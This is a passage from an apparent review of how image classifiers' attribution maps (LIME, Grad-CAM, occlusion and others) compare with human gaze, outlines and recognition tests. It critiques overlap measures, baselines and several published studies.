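### Measuring the match

For two outlined regions, the usual measure is again the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, calculated from areas instead of lists of patches. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the human region, and recall is the share of the human region that is highlighted. A simpler measure is the percentage of pixels on which the two maps agree, but it also counts pixels outside both regions, which make up most of the image when the object is small.

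The table shows the consequences for an image of 100 equal cells in which the object fills two.

| Highlighted cells | Cells that agree | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the object | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half of the object | 99% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| none | 98% | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| two cells in the wrong place | 96% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the object and eight other cells | 92% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

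A highlight that misses the object completely still agrees with the human map on 96% of the image, and a blank map agrees on even more. Both score higher than a highlight that contains the whole object but is too large. The Jaccard index avoids this problem, but it can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If people mark a bird's head and LIME highlights the whole bird, the index is low even though the highlight contains everything they marked.

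Heatmaps have to be cut off at some threshold before they have a Jaccard index. Two other kinds of measure use the full range of values. Pearson correlation is high if both maps are above their own averages in the same places, whatever their overall brightness. Distribution measures first scale each map so that its values add up to 1, and then compare the maps pixel by pixel. Stefani and colleagues define two of these, Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS) and chi-square similarity (CSS):

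JSS = 1 − ½ Σ [ P · log₂(P/M) + Q · log₂(Q/M) ], where M = (P + Q)/2

CSS = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

P and Q are the values of the two maps at a pixel, and the sums run over all pixels. Identical maps score 1 on both measures. Maps with no overlap score 0 on JSS and −1 on CSS.

Distribution measures can give a high score to a map that highlights nothing. Suppose a radiologist spends three-quarters of the time looking at one half of an X-ray and spreads their gaze evenly within each half. A map with the same value everywhere would then have a JSS of 0.95 and a CSS of 0.87. Its correlation with the radiologist's gaze would be undefined because the map doesn't vary, and adding faint random speckle would bring the correlation to about zero.

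### Baselines

A Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect by chance. If two regions each cover a fraction a of the image and are placed at random, their index is about a/(2 − a). That is 0.01 for regions that cover 2% of the image, but 0.25 for regions that cover 40%. An index of 0.25 could therefore be strong evidence of agreement if the regions are small, but it is no evidence if they each cover 40% of the image.

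Random placement is also too weak a baseline, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there. A blob in the centre of every image can match human maps fairly well without using the classifier or the photograph. A LIME map should match human maps better than this blob does before anyone treats the match as informative.

An outline of the whole object is a stricter baseline. If people mark a dog's head, and the head makes up a third of the dog, the outline of the whole dog has an index of 0.33. A LIME map that also scores 0.33 matches the region people marked no better than that outline does. Its score might show that the classifier responds to the dog, but not that the classifier and people rely on the same part of it.

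Agreement between people is a realistic upper limit for LIME's scores. If two people's maps of the same image have an index of 0.5 on average, a LIME map with an index of 0.45 matches a person's map almost as well as another person's does. Studies of LIME rarely report all of these baselines, so readers often have to work out what the scores could mean.

### LIME on blood cells

The highest published scores for LIME come from Schallner and colleagues, who trained a ResNet50 network to detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. The network classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They chose 100 infected cells, each with only one visible sign of infection, and marked the sign by hand. The network recognised 85 as infected. They compared the marked area in each of these 85 cells with the patch that LIME ranked highest.

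| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned the segmentation settings to maximise the average index, apparently on these same cells. This limits what can be inferred about the network from the scores, because tuning can discard every setting under which LIME ranked something other than the parasite first, even though it can't force LIME to rank the parasite first. For the scores to be independent evidence, they would have had to tune on some cells and report the results for others.

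The values also seem too high. The paper gives no formula for the index and doesn't state whether pixels outside both regions counted as agreement. For a round parasite 20 pixels wide, a highlight one pixel too large all round has a true Jaccard index of 0.83. To reach 0.98, the radius would have to be correct to about a tenth of a pixel. It is hard to see how compact watershed's small, even patches could follow hand-drawn outlines this closely in 85 cells, with almost no variation between cells.

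If background pixels did count, such values would be easy to reach. A score of 0.98 would mean that the two maps differed on about 2% of the image, which would happen if the parasite covered 1% of the image and LIME highlighted a patch of the same size in the wrong place. The ranking of the algorithms would then mostly reflect patch size, because a small patch can't add many wrong pixels. The 0.52 for default quickshift could mean only that its top patch was often very large. We can't tell from the published information which calculation the researchers used. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stated formula, the scores are weak evidence that LIME found the parasite, and even weaker evidence that one algorithm finds it better than another.

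Schallner and colleagues started a similar study of stressed tobacco plants but stopped when the network got only half of the test images right. Because the network had not learned the task, comparing its maps with human markings would have been of little use.

### LIME on lymph-node tissue

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) applied LIME to two networks that detect cancer in microscope images of 96 by 96 pixels. They used 10,000 masked images per explanation, after finding that this many made repeated runs almost identical. For about 40 images, they compared the regions LIME highlighted with outlines of cancerous tissue that pathologists and students had already drawn. They judged the match by eye and didn't calculate an overlap score.

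Ten images show correctly detected cancers. In six of them, the outline covered all or nearly all of the image, so almost any highlight would have fallen inside it. In the other four, the outline covered only part of the tissue, and the strongest highlights always lay inside it. These four images are better evidence than the malaria scores that a network responds to the diseased area, because LIME could have highlighted healthy tissue instead.

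The highlights were usually smaller than the outlined areas. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues suggest that the networks can classify images using less visual information than a pathologist. But the outlines mark all the cancerous tissue, rather than only the part a pathologist needs to recognise it. The labels also depend only on the central 32-by-32-pixel square, a ninth of the image. An image counts as cancerous if this square contains at least one pixel of tumour, so even a perfect classifier would not need to use all the tissue inside the outline.

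Where the tissue looked the same throughout the image, the LIME scores were often low everywhere, as expected mathematically for a classifier that needs only one of many similar patches. Felzenszwalb segmentation sometimes merged the uniform tissue into one large patch, which scored above 0.95. An overlap measure could rate one of these maps as a failure and the other as a success, although both explain the same prediction.

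Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues also observed that strong highlights often fell on enlarged, pale, irregular cell nuclei and rarely on small, dark, round ones. Pathologists use variation in the size of nuclei when they grade breast cancer. This suggests that the classifier and pathologists share a cue as well as a location, but the researchers noticed the pattern by eye in a small sample, and they call for pathologists to check such interpretations.

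### LIME on everyday photographs

Mohseni and Ragan used their outlines to test LIME explanations of Inception v3. Over the 100 photographs, precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58. If both figures came from the same pooled pixel counts, the Jaccard index was about 0.30, and LIME highlighted about 1.5 times as much area as people outlined.

They attribute the low precision to irrelevant regions in the LIME maps, such as two highlighted patches outside the cat in one photograph. They hope that future methods will match the outlines more closely. But if the network responded to those patches, a map without them would be less faithful to the network.

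The display settings could also explain some of the excess. If LIME showed its default five patches, some may have had little effect on the network's score, and any of those outside the outline lowered precision. Showing fewer patches would probably raise precision and lower recall without changing the network. A curve of precision against the number of patches would be more informative than a single pair of values.

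Precision also has to be compared with chance. A random highlight has an average precision equal to the share of the image that the human region covers. A precision of 0.39 would be well above chance if people had outlined a tenth of each photograph, but close to chance if they had outlined a third. Mohseni and Ragan don't report the size of the outlined areas or how well the ten people agreed.

### LIME on facial expressions

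In *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) trained 12 networks to distinguish anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Eleven reached 80% to 84% accuracy, and ResNet50 reached 74%. LIME divided each face into about 30 SLIC patches and made 1,000 masked images by blacking out patches.

The faces differed in shape and position, so the researchers located 68 points on each one, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and warped every LIME map onto a standard face. They averaged about 500 maps for each network and expression, and used an automatic threshold to turn the average into a highlighted region. Averaging removes much of LIME's random variation but hides differences between faces. A network that relied on the eyes in half of the photographs and the mouth in the other half would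 appear to use both in each one.

The study compared the regions LIME highlighted with masks based on the psychologists Wallace Friesen and Paul Ekman's description of facial expressions. The average Jaccard index was 0.25. InceptionV3 had the highest average, at 0.31, and AlexNet the lowest, at 0.21. By expression, the averages ranged from 0.18 for fear to 0.42 for disgust, for which InceptionV3 reached 0.59.

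Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks and people recognise expressions in largely different ways. That conclusion is too strong to draw from their masks, which show where the face moves but not which movements viewers use. The description of fear lists seven movements, including several around the eyes, but people may recognise fear from fewer. Happiness involves the cheeks and the corners of the lips, but a smile alone might be enough for people and networks alike. In either case, a network that used the same cue as people would still match the mask poorly.

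High scores are also ambiguous. The mouth was important to the networks for almost every expression, and the nose for several. Disgust changes these parts of the face, so a network that always relied on the centre of the face would match the disgust mask well without having learned anything specific to disgust. Comparing each map with the masks for the other five expressions would test this. If the anger maps matched the disgust mask as well as the disgust maps did, the high score would be weak evidence about how the networks recognise disgust.

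### Geneticists' gaze and occlusion maps

Duong and colleagues' study includes two of the baselines missing from the LIME studies, though it didn't use LIME. They tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians and 22 other people as they viewed 16 photographs for seven seconds each. Ten photographs showed children with different genetic conditions and six showed unaffected children. Clinicians correctly judged whether the child had a condition 85.6% of the time, and the others 76.9%.

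A set of five networks identified the exact condition, or its absence, in 13 of the 16 photographs. To explain the networks, Duong and colleagues made occlusion maps with a black square of 20 by 20 pixels. To make the comparison fairer, they subtracted each group's average gaze pattern from its heatmaps, because almost everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. They also cut the occlusion maps to the same area as the gaze maps, about 7% of the face at a low threshold and 3.5% at a high one.

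| Comparison | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' gaze and occlusion maps | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Clinicians' gaze and other people's gaze | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Two random regions of the face (calculated) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first two rows give average Jaccard indices for people who judged the photograph correctly. The occlusion maps matched the clinicians' gaze several times better than random regions would, but much less well than other people's gaze did. At both thresholds, their overlap with the clinicians' gaze was about a quarter of the way from chance to the level of human agreement. This estimate is rough because the comparison with the networks covers nine photographs, while the one between people covers all 16. Averaging gaze across a group also makes agreement between people appear higher than it would be between two individuals.

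The gap doesn't prove that the networks used different signs of disease. Hiding a 20-by-20-pixel square, which covers 0.2% of a 448-by-448-pixel photograph, may have little effect on a network's score when a feature is large or appears on both sides of the face. The tasks also differed slightly. Duong and colleagues selected people who had recognised that a child was affected, whether or not they could name the condition, while the occlusion maps explained the networks' scores for the specific condition.

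### Birds, X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues compared human gaze with the maps of three types of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines nearby pixels step by step. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into small squares and relates them all to each other, while Vision Mamba processes similar squares in sequence. None of the networks was trained on gaze data, so any match with human gaze was not something they were directly trained to produce.

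These maps also come from methods other than LIME. For ResNet-50, the researchers used Grad-CAM and two related methods, including Score-CAM, which weights the feature grids by class scores instead of gradients. For the other networks, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers. The table gives average results on test images, where "r" is the Pearson correlation.

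| Network and map | Birds, JSS | Birds, r | X-rays, JSS | X-rays, r | Faces, JSS | Faces, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| ViT, LRP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| ViT with frozen layers, LRP | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

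For birds and faces, JSS and correlation rank the networks in almost the same order. For X-rays, the two measures conflict. Vision Mamba has the highest JSS and a CSS of 0.87, but its correlation with the radiologist's gaze is almost zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as a map that correctly shows where to look but not how strongly.

A nearly uniform map would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of a radiologist who favoured one half of the X-ray, a map with no preference had a CSS of 0.87. Its JSS was 0.95 rather than the published 0.82, but the published JSS values don't fit the published formula. Under that formula, JSS can't be lower than (1 + CSS)/2, which is 0.94 for Vision Mamba. The values do fit a common variant that subtracts the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. The uniform map also scores 0.82 with this variant.

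This means that the high scores aren't evidence that Vision Mamba used the right part of the image. It doesn't prove that the network's maps were uniform, and Stefani and colleagues describe the ones they inspected as highly localised. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate of the networks on X-rays, at 63.6%, compared with 81.3% for the fully trained transformer.

The same caution applies to Stefani and colleagues' result for frozen layers. Freezing most of the transformer's layers, so that training adjusted only the final part, raised JSS on X-rays from 0.48 to 0.65 and lowered accuracy to 73.8%. They take this as evidence that a network can match people's attention better while classifying worse. But the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, indicating a worse match. On birds, full training improved accuracy, JSS and correlation.

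A high correlation for faces does not necessarily mean that the maps emphasise the same features. People looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks, yet the correlation was about 0.7, probably because both kinds of map were bright on the face and dark elsewhere. When Duong and colleagues subtracted people's usual way of looking at faces, the match between gaze and network was low. The studies used different tasks, networks and measures, but together they suggest that much of the agreement on faces may come from this shared pattern of bright faces and dark surroundings.

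The ranking of the networks may also depend partly on how the maps were made. ResNet-50's maps come from a 14 by 14 grid and look blurred when enlarged, much like a gaze map. The transformer's maps have four times as many cells and show finer detail. Blurring all the maps to the same degree would show how much of ResNet-50's lead comes from the network.

### Maps designed to resemble gaze

*FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) presents an explanation method designed to imitate human vision. It blurs the photograph except around one point, and moves that point to where sharp detail most helps the classifier. After several such steps, it places a round blob at each chosen point and adds the blobs together.

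Panda and colleagues explained a vision transformer's predictions on 1,003 photographs that people had viewed freely, and measured how strongly each explanation map marked where their eyes had rested. FovEx scored 14% higher than RISE, the masking method most similar to LIME in this comparison. Because the viewers had no recognition task, the result shows similarity to people's general viewing habits, not to the cues they use to name objects. FovEx also builds its maps from blobs, much as software builds gaze maps from fixations, which could raise its score whichever cues the classifier uses.

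On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Panda and colleagues tested separately how well the maps described the transformer. FovEx, whose maps best matched people's gaze, had the best insertion result, 0.84 compared with 0.78 for RISE. It had the worst deletion result, 0.24, where lower is better and the other explanation methods scored between 0.155 and 0.20. They explain that FovEx searches for regions that preserve the prediction, not for those whose removal does the most damage.

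### Training networks to match human maps

Linsley and colleagues used the ClickMe maps to teach a network which parts of an image people consider important. The network had an attention mechanism, which learns to give some parts of the image more weight than others. Training with the maps significantly improved the network's accuracy and made its visual features more similar to those people use.

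The improvement in accuracy shows that human maps contain useful information that the class labels don't. But after such training, a match between the network's maps and people's is no longer evidence that they arrived at the same cues independently. The network could also learn to give the marked parts more weight but rely on a different feature inside them than people do. To find out whether the training changed the cue, researchers would have to alter features within the marked parts and compare the network's responses with people's.

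### What holds across objects, medical images and faces

In photographs and lymph-node images, LIME's highlights fell at least partly on the object or tissue that people had marked. The facial-expression study couldn't test this because its images contained little besides the face. LIME highlighted a larger area than people marked in everyday photographs, but a smaller area than pathologists marked in lymph-node images. Users choose how many patches to display, so these size differences are weak evidence of how much of the image a classifier needs.

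Across all three kinds of image, the choice of reference and measure affects the result. An outline of a tumour marks all the diseased tissue, and a mask of facial muscles marks everything that moves, but neither shows which part people need. Gaze maps come closer to showing this when viewers have to recognise something, though they also include eye movements due to habit and searching. A low score may therefore come from a poor reference map even if the classifier uses the same cue as people.

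High overlap doesn't show that people and the classifier use the same feature of the shared region, as in the example of the guitar's fretboard. If both favour a bird's head, researchers need further tests. Changing the colour of the feathers while keeping the beak would affect only a classifier that relied on colour, and showing people the head alone would test whether they can recognise the bird from it.

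## Tests of recognition from the highlighted parts alone

A recognition test hides everything in a picture except the selected parts and measures whether a person or a classifier can still name the object. Overlap with human outlines doesn't measure this. If people outline the body of a guitar and LIME highlights only the neck, the Jaccard index is zero, yet most people could probably recognise a guitar from its neck. Conversely, a highlight might cover nearly all of a dining table that people had outlined but miss the plates that distinguish it from a desk, so the overlap would be high even though the table would be hard to identify.

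Experimenters have to hide everything outside the highlighted parts because people can usually recognize what is in an ordinary photograph without help. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which people classified fully visible images no better with attribution maps than without them, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas.

As in the pizza example, recognising an object from the highlighted region alone doesn't show that anyone relies on that region when the whole picture is visible. This applies to people and animals as well as classifiers, because a visual system can detect a feature without using it to recognise the object, as *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* points out.

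### Bubbles, a random-masking method for people

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a way to find out which parts of a picture people need without asking them. In the original version, which *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes, the experimenter covers the picture with a black mask that has round openings in random places. The viewer classifies what is visible, and the openings move from one trial to the next. After many trials, the simplest score for a spot j is

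Bⱼ = correct answers with spot j visible / all trials with spot j visible

This is the RISE formula, with a person's right and wrong answers in place of the classifier's score.

The parts people use depend on the question as well as the picture. In *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*, Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin studied how people identify a face, judge its gender, and decide whether it has an expression. The same face can therefore have a different map for each task, much as LIME produces a different map for each class.

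Because Bubbles doesn't rely on self-reports, it also works with animals. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used it with pigeons and found that the features the birds used overlapped with those people had used in Gosselin and Schyns's experiments. Researchers could compare people with a classifier in the same way, by giving both the same masked pictures and the same choice of answers, but none of the studies below did. This would be fairer than comparing a LIME map with gaze, since the maps for people and the classifier would both show how visible fragments affect the answer.

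One obstacle is the number of trials. LIME runs the classifier on 1,000 copies of one photograph, but a person who has recognised the guitar once will probably remember it in later copies. Experimenters can avoid this by combining trials from many similar pictures. *The dual nature of the human face*, a Bubbles study of judgements of trustworthiness and dominance, used 300 computer-generated faces with their eyes, noses and mouths aligned. Photographs of guitars are much harder to align.

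Like LIME, Bubbles also cannot distinguish a viewer who needs every part of an object from one who needs any one part. If the neck and the body of a guitar are each visible in half of the trials, seeing the neck improves accuracy by 50 percentage points whether the viewer needs both parts or either one. The two viewers differ only in overall accuracy, which is 25% for the one who needs both parts and 75% for the one who needs either. Murray and Gold (2004) make a related objection, showing that a rule Gosselin and Schyns often use to interpret their results is valid for linear observers, whose responses depend on a weighted sum of what they see, but not for non-linear observers in general.

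### The same fragments for people and a network

Müller and colleagues compared fragments chosen by people with fragments chosen by attribution methods, and tested people and a network on them. They used 60 photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Twenty showed objects (lighthouses or windmills), twenty indoor scenes (offices or dining rooms) and twenty landscapes (deserts or wheat fields).

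The researchers made four fragments of each photograph, each showing 5% of the image with the rest in black. Two were based on the gaze and drawings of the 25 participants in their earlier experiment. The gaze was not entirely natural, because those participants had been asked to look deliberately at the relevant areas. The other two came from Grad-CAM and XRAI maps of a ResNet-152 network trained on Places365.

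In the first experiment, 24 people read a class label for one second, then saw a fragment and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Half of the labels were wrong and could be any of the other five classes, so many were easy to rule out. Someone who can't identify a dark square as a computer screen can still tell that it isn't part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore took the wrong labels from the same type of image, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. In the third, 32 people who had already done one of these tasks rated how well each fragment depicted its class, from 1 to 10. Finally, the researchers ran the network on the fragments and checked whether the right class was among its five most probable.

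The table gives mean response times and error rates for the first two experiments, in which guessing would give a 50% error rate. The last column shows how many of the 20 photographs the network recognised.

| Images | Fragments from | First experiment | Second experiment | Mean rating | Network, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | gaze | 881 ms, 3.1% | 900 ms, 4.0% | 9.4 | 7 |
| Objects | drawing | 850 ms, 4.2% | 828 ms, 4.2% | 9.7 | 16 |
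| Objects | Grad-CAM | 980 ms, 11.9% | 1,059 ms, 15.0% | 6.7 | 6 |
| Objects | XRAI | 962 ms, 9.2% | 947 ms, 7.5% | 8.6 | 10 |
| Indoor scenes | gaze | 980 ms, 4.9% | 1,026 ms, 6.2% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Indoor scenes | drawing | 985 ms, 4.9% | 995 ms, 9.0% | 6.8 | 0 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 938 ms, 5.4% | 976 ms, 6.0% | 7.2 | 0 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 1,210 ms, 12.5% | 1,292 ms, 16.2% | 4.5 | 0 |
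| Landscapes | gaze | 1,006 ms, 10.0% | 1,014 ms, 12.9% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Landscapes | drawing | 974 ms, 12.1% | 947 ms, 10.4% | 7.0 | 3 |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 987 ms, 11.3% | 1,002 ms, 15.0% | 7.0 | 3 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 1,141 ms, 17.9% | 1,088 ms, 19.4% | 5.7 | 0 |

For indoor scenes and landscapes, people did about as well with Grad-CAM's fragments as with the human ones. They did worse for objects, because Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. XRAI did well on objects but badly on indoor scenes, most clearly in the second experiment and the ratings. In indoor scenes it tended to select areas with clear edges, such as windows, chair seats and dark computer screens, while Grad-CAM more often selected the dishes on a dining table. XRAI's advantage for objects is less certain than its weakness on indoor scenes, because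 in the first experiment its fragments of objects also caused significantly more errors than the human ones.

Each type of image included only two classes, which limits how far the pattern generalises. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings that people recognise by the top. Müller and colleagues note that Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are all equally informative, and XRAI on rooms that people can identify from a single object, such as a kitchen with a stove.

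People did almost equally well with gaze and drawings, but the network recognised 16 objects from the drawings and only 7 from gaze. It also did better with the drawings than with the fragments that attribution methods selected to explain its decisions. The gaze fragments were often scattered blobs, and the researchers suspect that their sharp edges made recognition harder for the network, whereas people could ignore them. The drawings were more compact, which may also have given them an advantage over the attribution methods. The network's better results with drawings therefore need not mean that it normally relies on the areas people drew.

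The network's zeros for indoor scenes can't be compared directly with people's low error rates, because people only had to accept or reject one label, while the network chose from 365 classes. The network did better on indoor scenes when the researchers enlarged the fragments, and XRAI overtook the other sources at about 25% of the image. With more than 30% visible, the network had the right class in its top five for about 90% of XRAI's indoor scenes. People saw only the 5% fragments, so the experiments can't show whether larger XRAI fragments would have been easier for them too.

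### Revealing superpixels in order of importance

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) built their fragments from superpixels, as LIME does, so their study is more relevant to LIME. They took 300 ImageNet photographs from 50 object classes and divided each into 50 segments. Sixty-eight online workers saw the labelled photographs and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Five workers ranked the segments of each photograph, and the researchers merged their rankings. The researchers then used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to rank the same segments for three networks.

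A second group of 309 workers saw the segments appear one at a time, in either the human order or one network's order. After each segment, they could make up to three guesses or ask for another segment. Whoever needed the fewest segments received a small bonus. The table shows the average number of segments people needed for the photographs they recognised, with easy and difficult photographs listed separately.

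| Order chosen by | Segments, easy | Segments, difficult | Photographs recognised | Recognised within five segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 217 | 33 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 222 | 62 |
| Inception-V3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 236 | 21 |
| VGG19 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 244 | 16 |

Müller and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people need fewer machine-chosen than human-chosen segments. This is true of only one of the three networks, Inception-ResNet-V2, and by less than one segment on average. The averages also cover different photographs, so an order would look faster if nobody recognised the hardest ones from it. In a fairer comparison using the same photographs, Inception-ResNet-V2's order was faster on 130 and the human order on 98. The human order was faster more often than it was slower against each of the other two networks.

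Overlap with the segments people choose can be a poor guide to recognition. Zhang and colleagues measured the precision of each network's top five segments, which is the share that people had also chosen. On easy photographs, precision was 0.89 for Inception-V3 and 0.87 for Inception-ResNet-V2, yet people needed two more segments with Inception-V3's order than with Inception-ResNet-V2's. VGG19's precision was only 0.43, not far above the 0.36 expected from random choice if people had picked 18 of the 50 segments, their average. Its order was the slowest, but people eventually recognised the most photographs with it. Part of the reason may be that SHAP scored nearly all segments for VGG19, while the other orders became random once their scored or selected segments ran out.

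Zhang and colleagues attribute Inception-ResNet-V2's early lead to context. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people ranked pieces of the kimono first, whereas the model also picked out the women's faces. One explanation is that people use more context than they realise. Müller and colleagues object that the task may have produced the result, because people asked which segments identify an object will naturally click on the object, even if they normally rely on its surroundings as well. The ranking may therefore reflect how people understood the question rather than which areas they use to recognise the picture.

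The instructions encouraged workers to include contextual cues, which weakens this objection. But the workers already knew the label and had no reason to think about what a stranger would need to guess it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose different segments if asked to pick ones that would help someone else.

Context can't be the whole explanation, because VGG19's order tended to reveal the surroundings first and was the slowest. For a photograph of a boathouse, people's choice of mostly boathouse segments worked better than the networks' choice of sky, river and grass. Redundancy may also matter, because once one piece of a kimono is visible, the next piece adds little, while a face adds something new. The segments ranked highest for individual importance, including the five patches that LIME highlights by default, therefore aren't necessarily the smallest set from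 which someone can recognise the picture.

### Gaze as a guide for a new network

In an experiment on birds, a network recognized species more accurately from the pixels people looked at than from those attribution maps highlighted. Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, collected the gaze recordings that Stefani and colleagues later compared with attribution maps. They kept the most important 5% of pixels in each photograph, according to either gaze or an attribution map, and blacked out the rest. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. It identified 81% of the test photographs correctly among 200 species with gaze and about 70% with attribution maps, compared with 85.58% for a network trained on whole photographs.

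Gaze's lead was much smaller when the researchers averaged accuracy over fragments of all sizes. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.716 for gaze and 0.706 for Grad-CAM, the best of the four attribution methods. Gaze was therefore most useful for choosing the first few pixels.

This is partly because participants compared two similar species before each photograph and could learn where the birds differed. In 84.4% of the photographs, they looked longest at the body part that differed most between the two species. Stefani and colleagues add that gaze might be more scattered if the species looked less alike. People naming a bird without first comparing two species might also choose less useful areas.

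The new network can learn to use whatever the fragments contain, so its accuracy shows how much information they carry about the species, not whether an attribution map correctly identifies what the original network used. Müller and colleagues did not retrain their network, and it did poorly on the gaze fragments. Those fragments were also more scattered, so retraining may not be the only reason for the difference.

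The position of the visible pixels could also have helped identify the species. The 200 species formed 100 pairs, and people may have looked at the wing for one pair and at the throat for another. A new network could then narrow down the species from the shape of the mask. Attribution maps can also leak information about the species, because they depend on the class they explain. Training a network on the masks alone would measure this effect.

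Rong and colleagues also added crops chosen using human gaze to the training photographs, which raised accuracy on whole photographs from 85.58% to 88.00%. Crops chosen using Grad-CAM and integrated gradients raised it to 87.68% and 87.73%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on human gaze.

### Cut-outs made with LIME

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, tested LIME itself in a pilot study. They photographed seven everyday objects and made two paper cut-outs of each. One showed the superpixels LIME selected to explain Inception v3's label, and the other showed the regions a volunteer had marked as most relevant to their own label. Twenty researchers from various disciplines each saw one cut-out of every object, chosen at random, and tried to name the object. Fifteen submitted their questionnaires.

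Participants named the object correctly in 75.64% of cases when the cut-out explained the right label, and in 18.52% when it explained a wrong one. These figures match 59 of 78 answers and 5 of 27. The explanations may not be the reason for this large difference, because an object that the network or a volunteer had misnamed could have been hard to recognise from any cut-out.

The percentages also combine results for LIME's cut-outs and people's. Schuessler and Weiß report only significant results, and they don't report a difference in recognition between the two kinds. With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a considerable difference. The researchers also smoothed the rough edges of LIME's cut-outs by hand, so participants did not see LIME's exact output.

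Cut-outs made by people and by LIME could look different even when they were recognisable. Participants who saw one cut-out of an object could barely tell whether a person or LIME had made it, and answered correctly 57.45% of the time. This rose to 82.52% when they saw both cut-outs beside the original photograph. Some said that people had chosen regions that showed the overall shape, while LIME had selected distinctive patterns in smaller areas.

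Participants also trusted the human cut-outs more, with an average rating of 3.83 out of 5 compared with 2.99 for LIME. That is 28% higher, although the study's summary gives 79%, which seems to come from comparing the ratings for right labels (3.89) and wrong labels (2.17).

Of the larger studies, Zhang and colleagues' is the most relevant to LIME because it used superpixels. But it ranked them with SHAP, which can order the same patches differently from LIME, especially when several patches work only in combination. LIME's order might therefore have helped people more or less than SHAP's did. Like LIME, XRAI takes the outlines of its regions from the image, so LIME could share XRAI's tendency to select a clean-edged area, such as a dark screen, that means little by itself. The results for Grad-CAM's coarse grid and for the pixel maps of birds are less likely to apply to LIME.

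Good recognition from LIME's patches would be weak evidence about what the classifier used. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which people classified fragments more accurately when an attribution method produced connected areas instead of scattered pixels, and their results did not match automated measures of faithfulness. LIME always produces connected patches, so people may recognise an object from them even if the classifier hardly used them. Comparing recognition from LIME's patches with recognition from an equal number of randomly chosen patches of the same object would show how much LIME's scores contribute.

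## Tests of whether classifiers use shape, texture or background

A LIME map that highlights a dog's head, like one that highlights a guitar's fretboard, doesn't show which cue in that region affected the classification. It could be the outline of the ears, the texture or colour of the fur, or the arrangement of the eyes and muzzle.

Some explanation methods try to name the cue as well as the region. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes the evidence by size and form, so its explanation might mention a large elongated structure. It calls this the missing half of ordinary attribution maps, which show only where the evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) labels each superpixel with the internal feature that contributed most there. In a photograph of a lizard and a stone wall, one feature responded to lizard heads and legs,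 and another to a grainy texture found on both the scales and the stones. A highlighted patch of lizard could therefore owe its score to a texture that the wall shares. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) notes that two concepts in the same place can have very different scores. But people usually have to name internal features by looking at what activates them, and they can get the name wrong. A more direct test is to change one property of the image and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

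### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture point to different answers. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. The measure was

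shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks had recognised the original objects and textures, so unfamiliar material can't explain the result.

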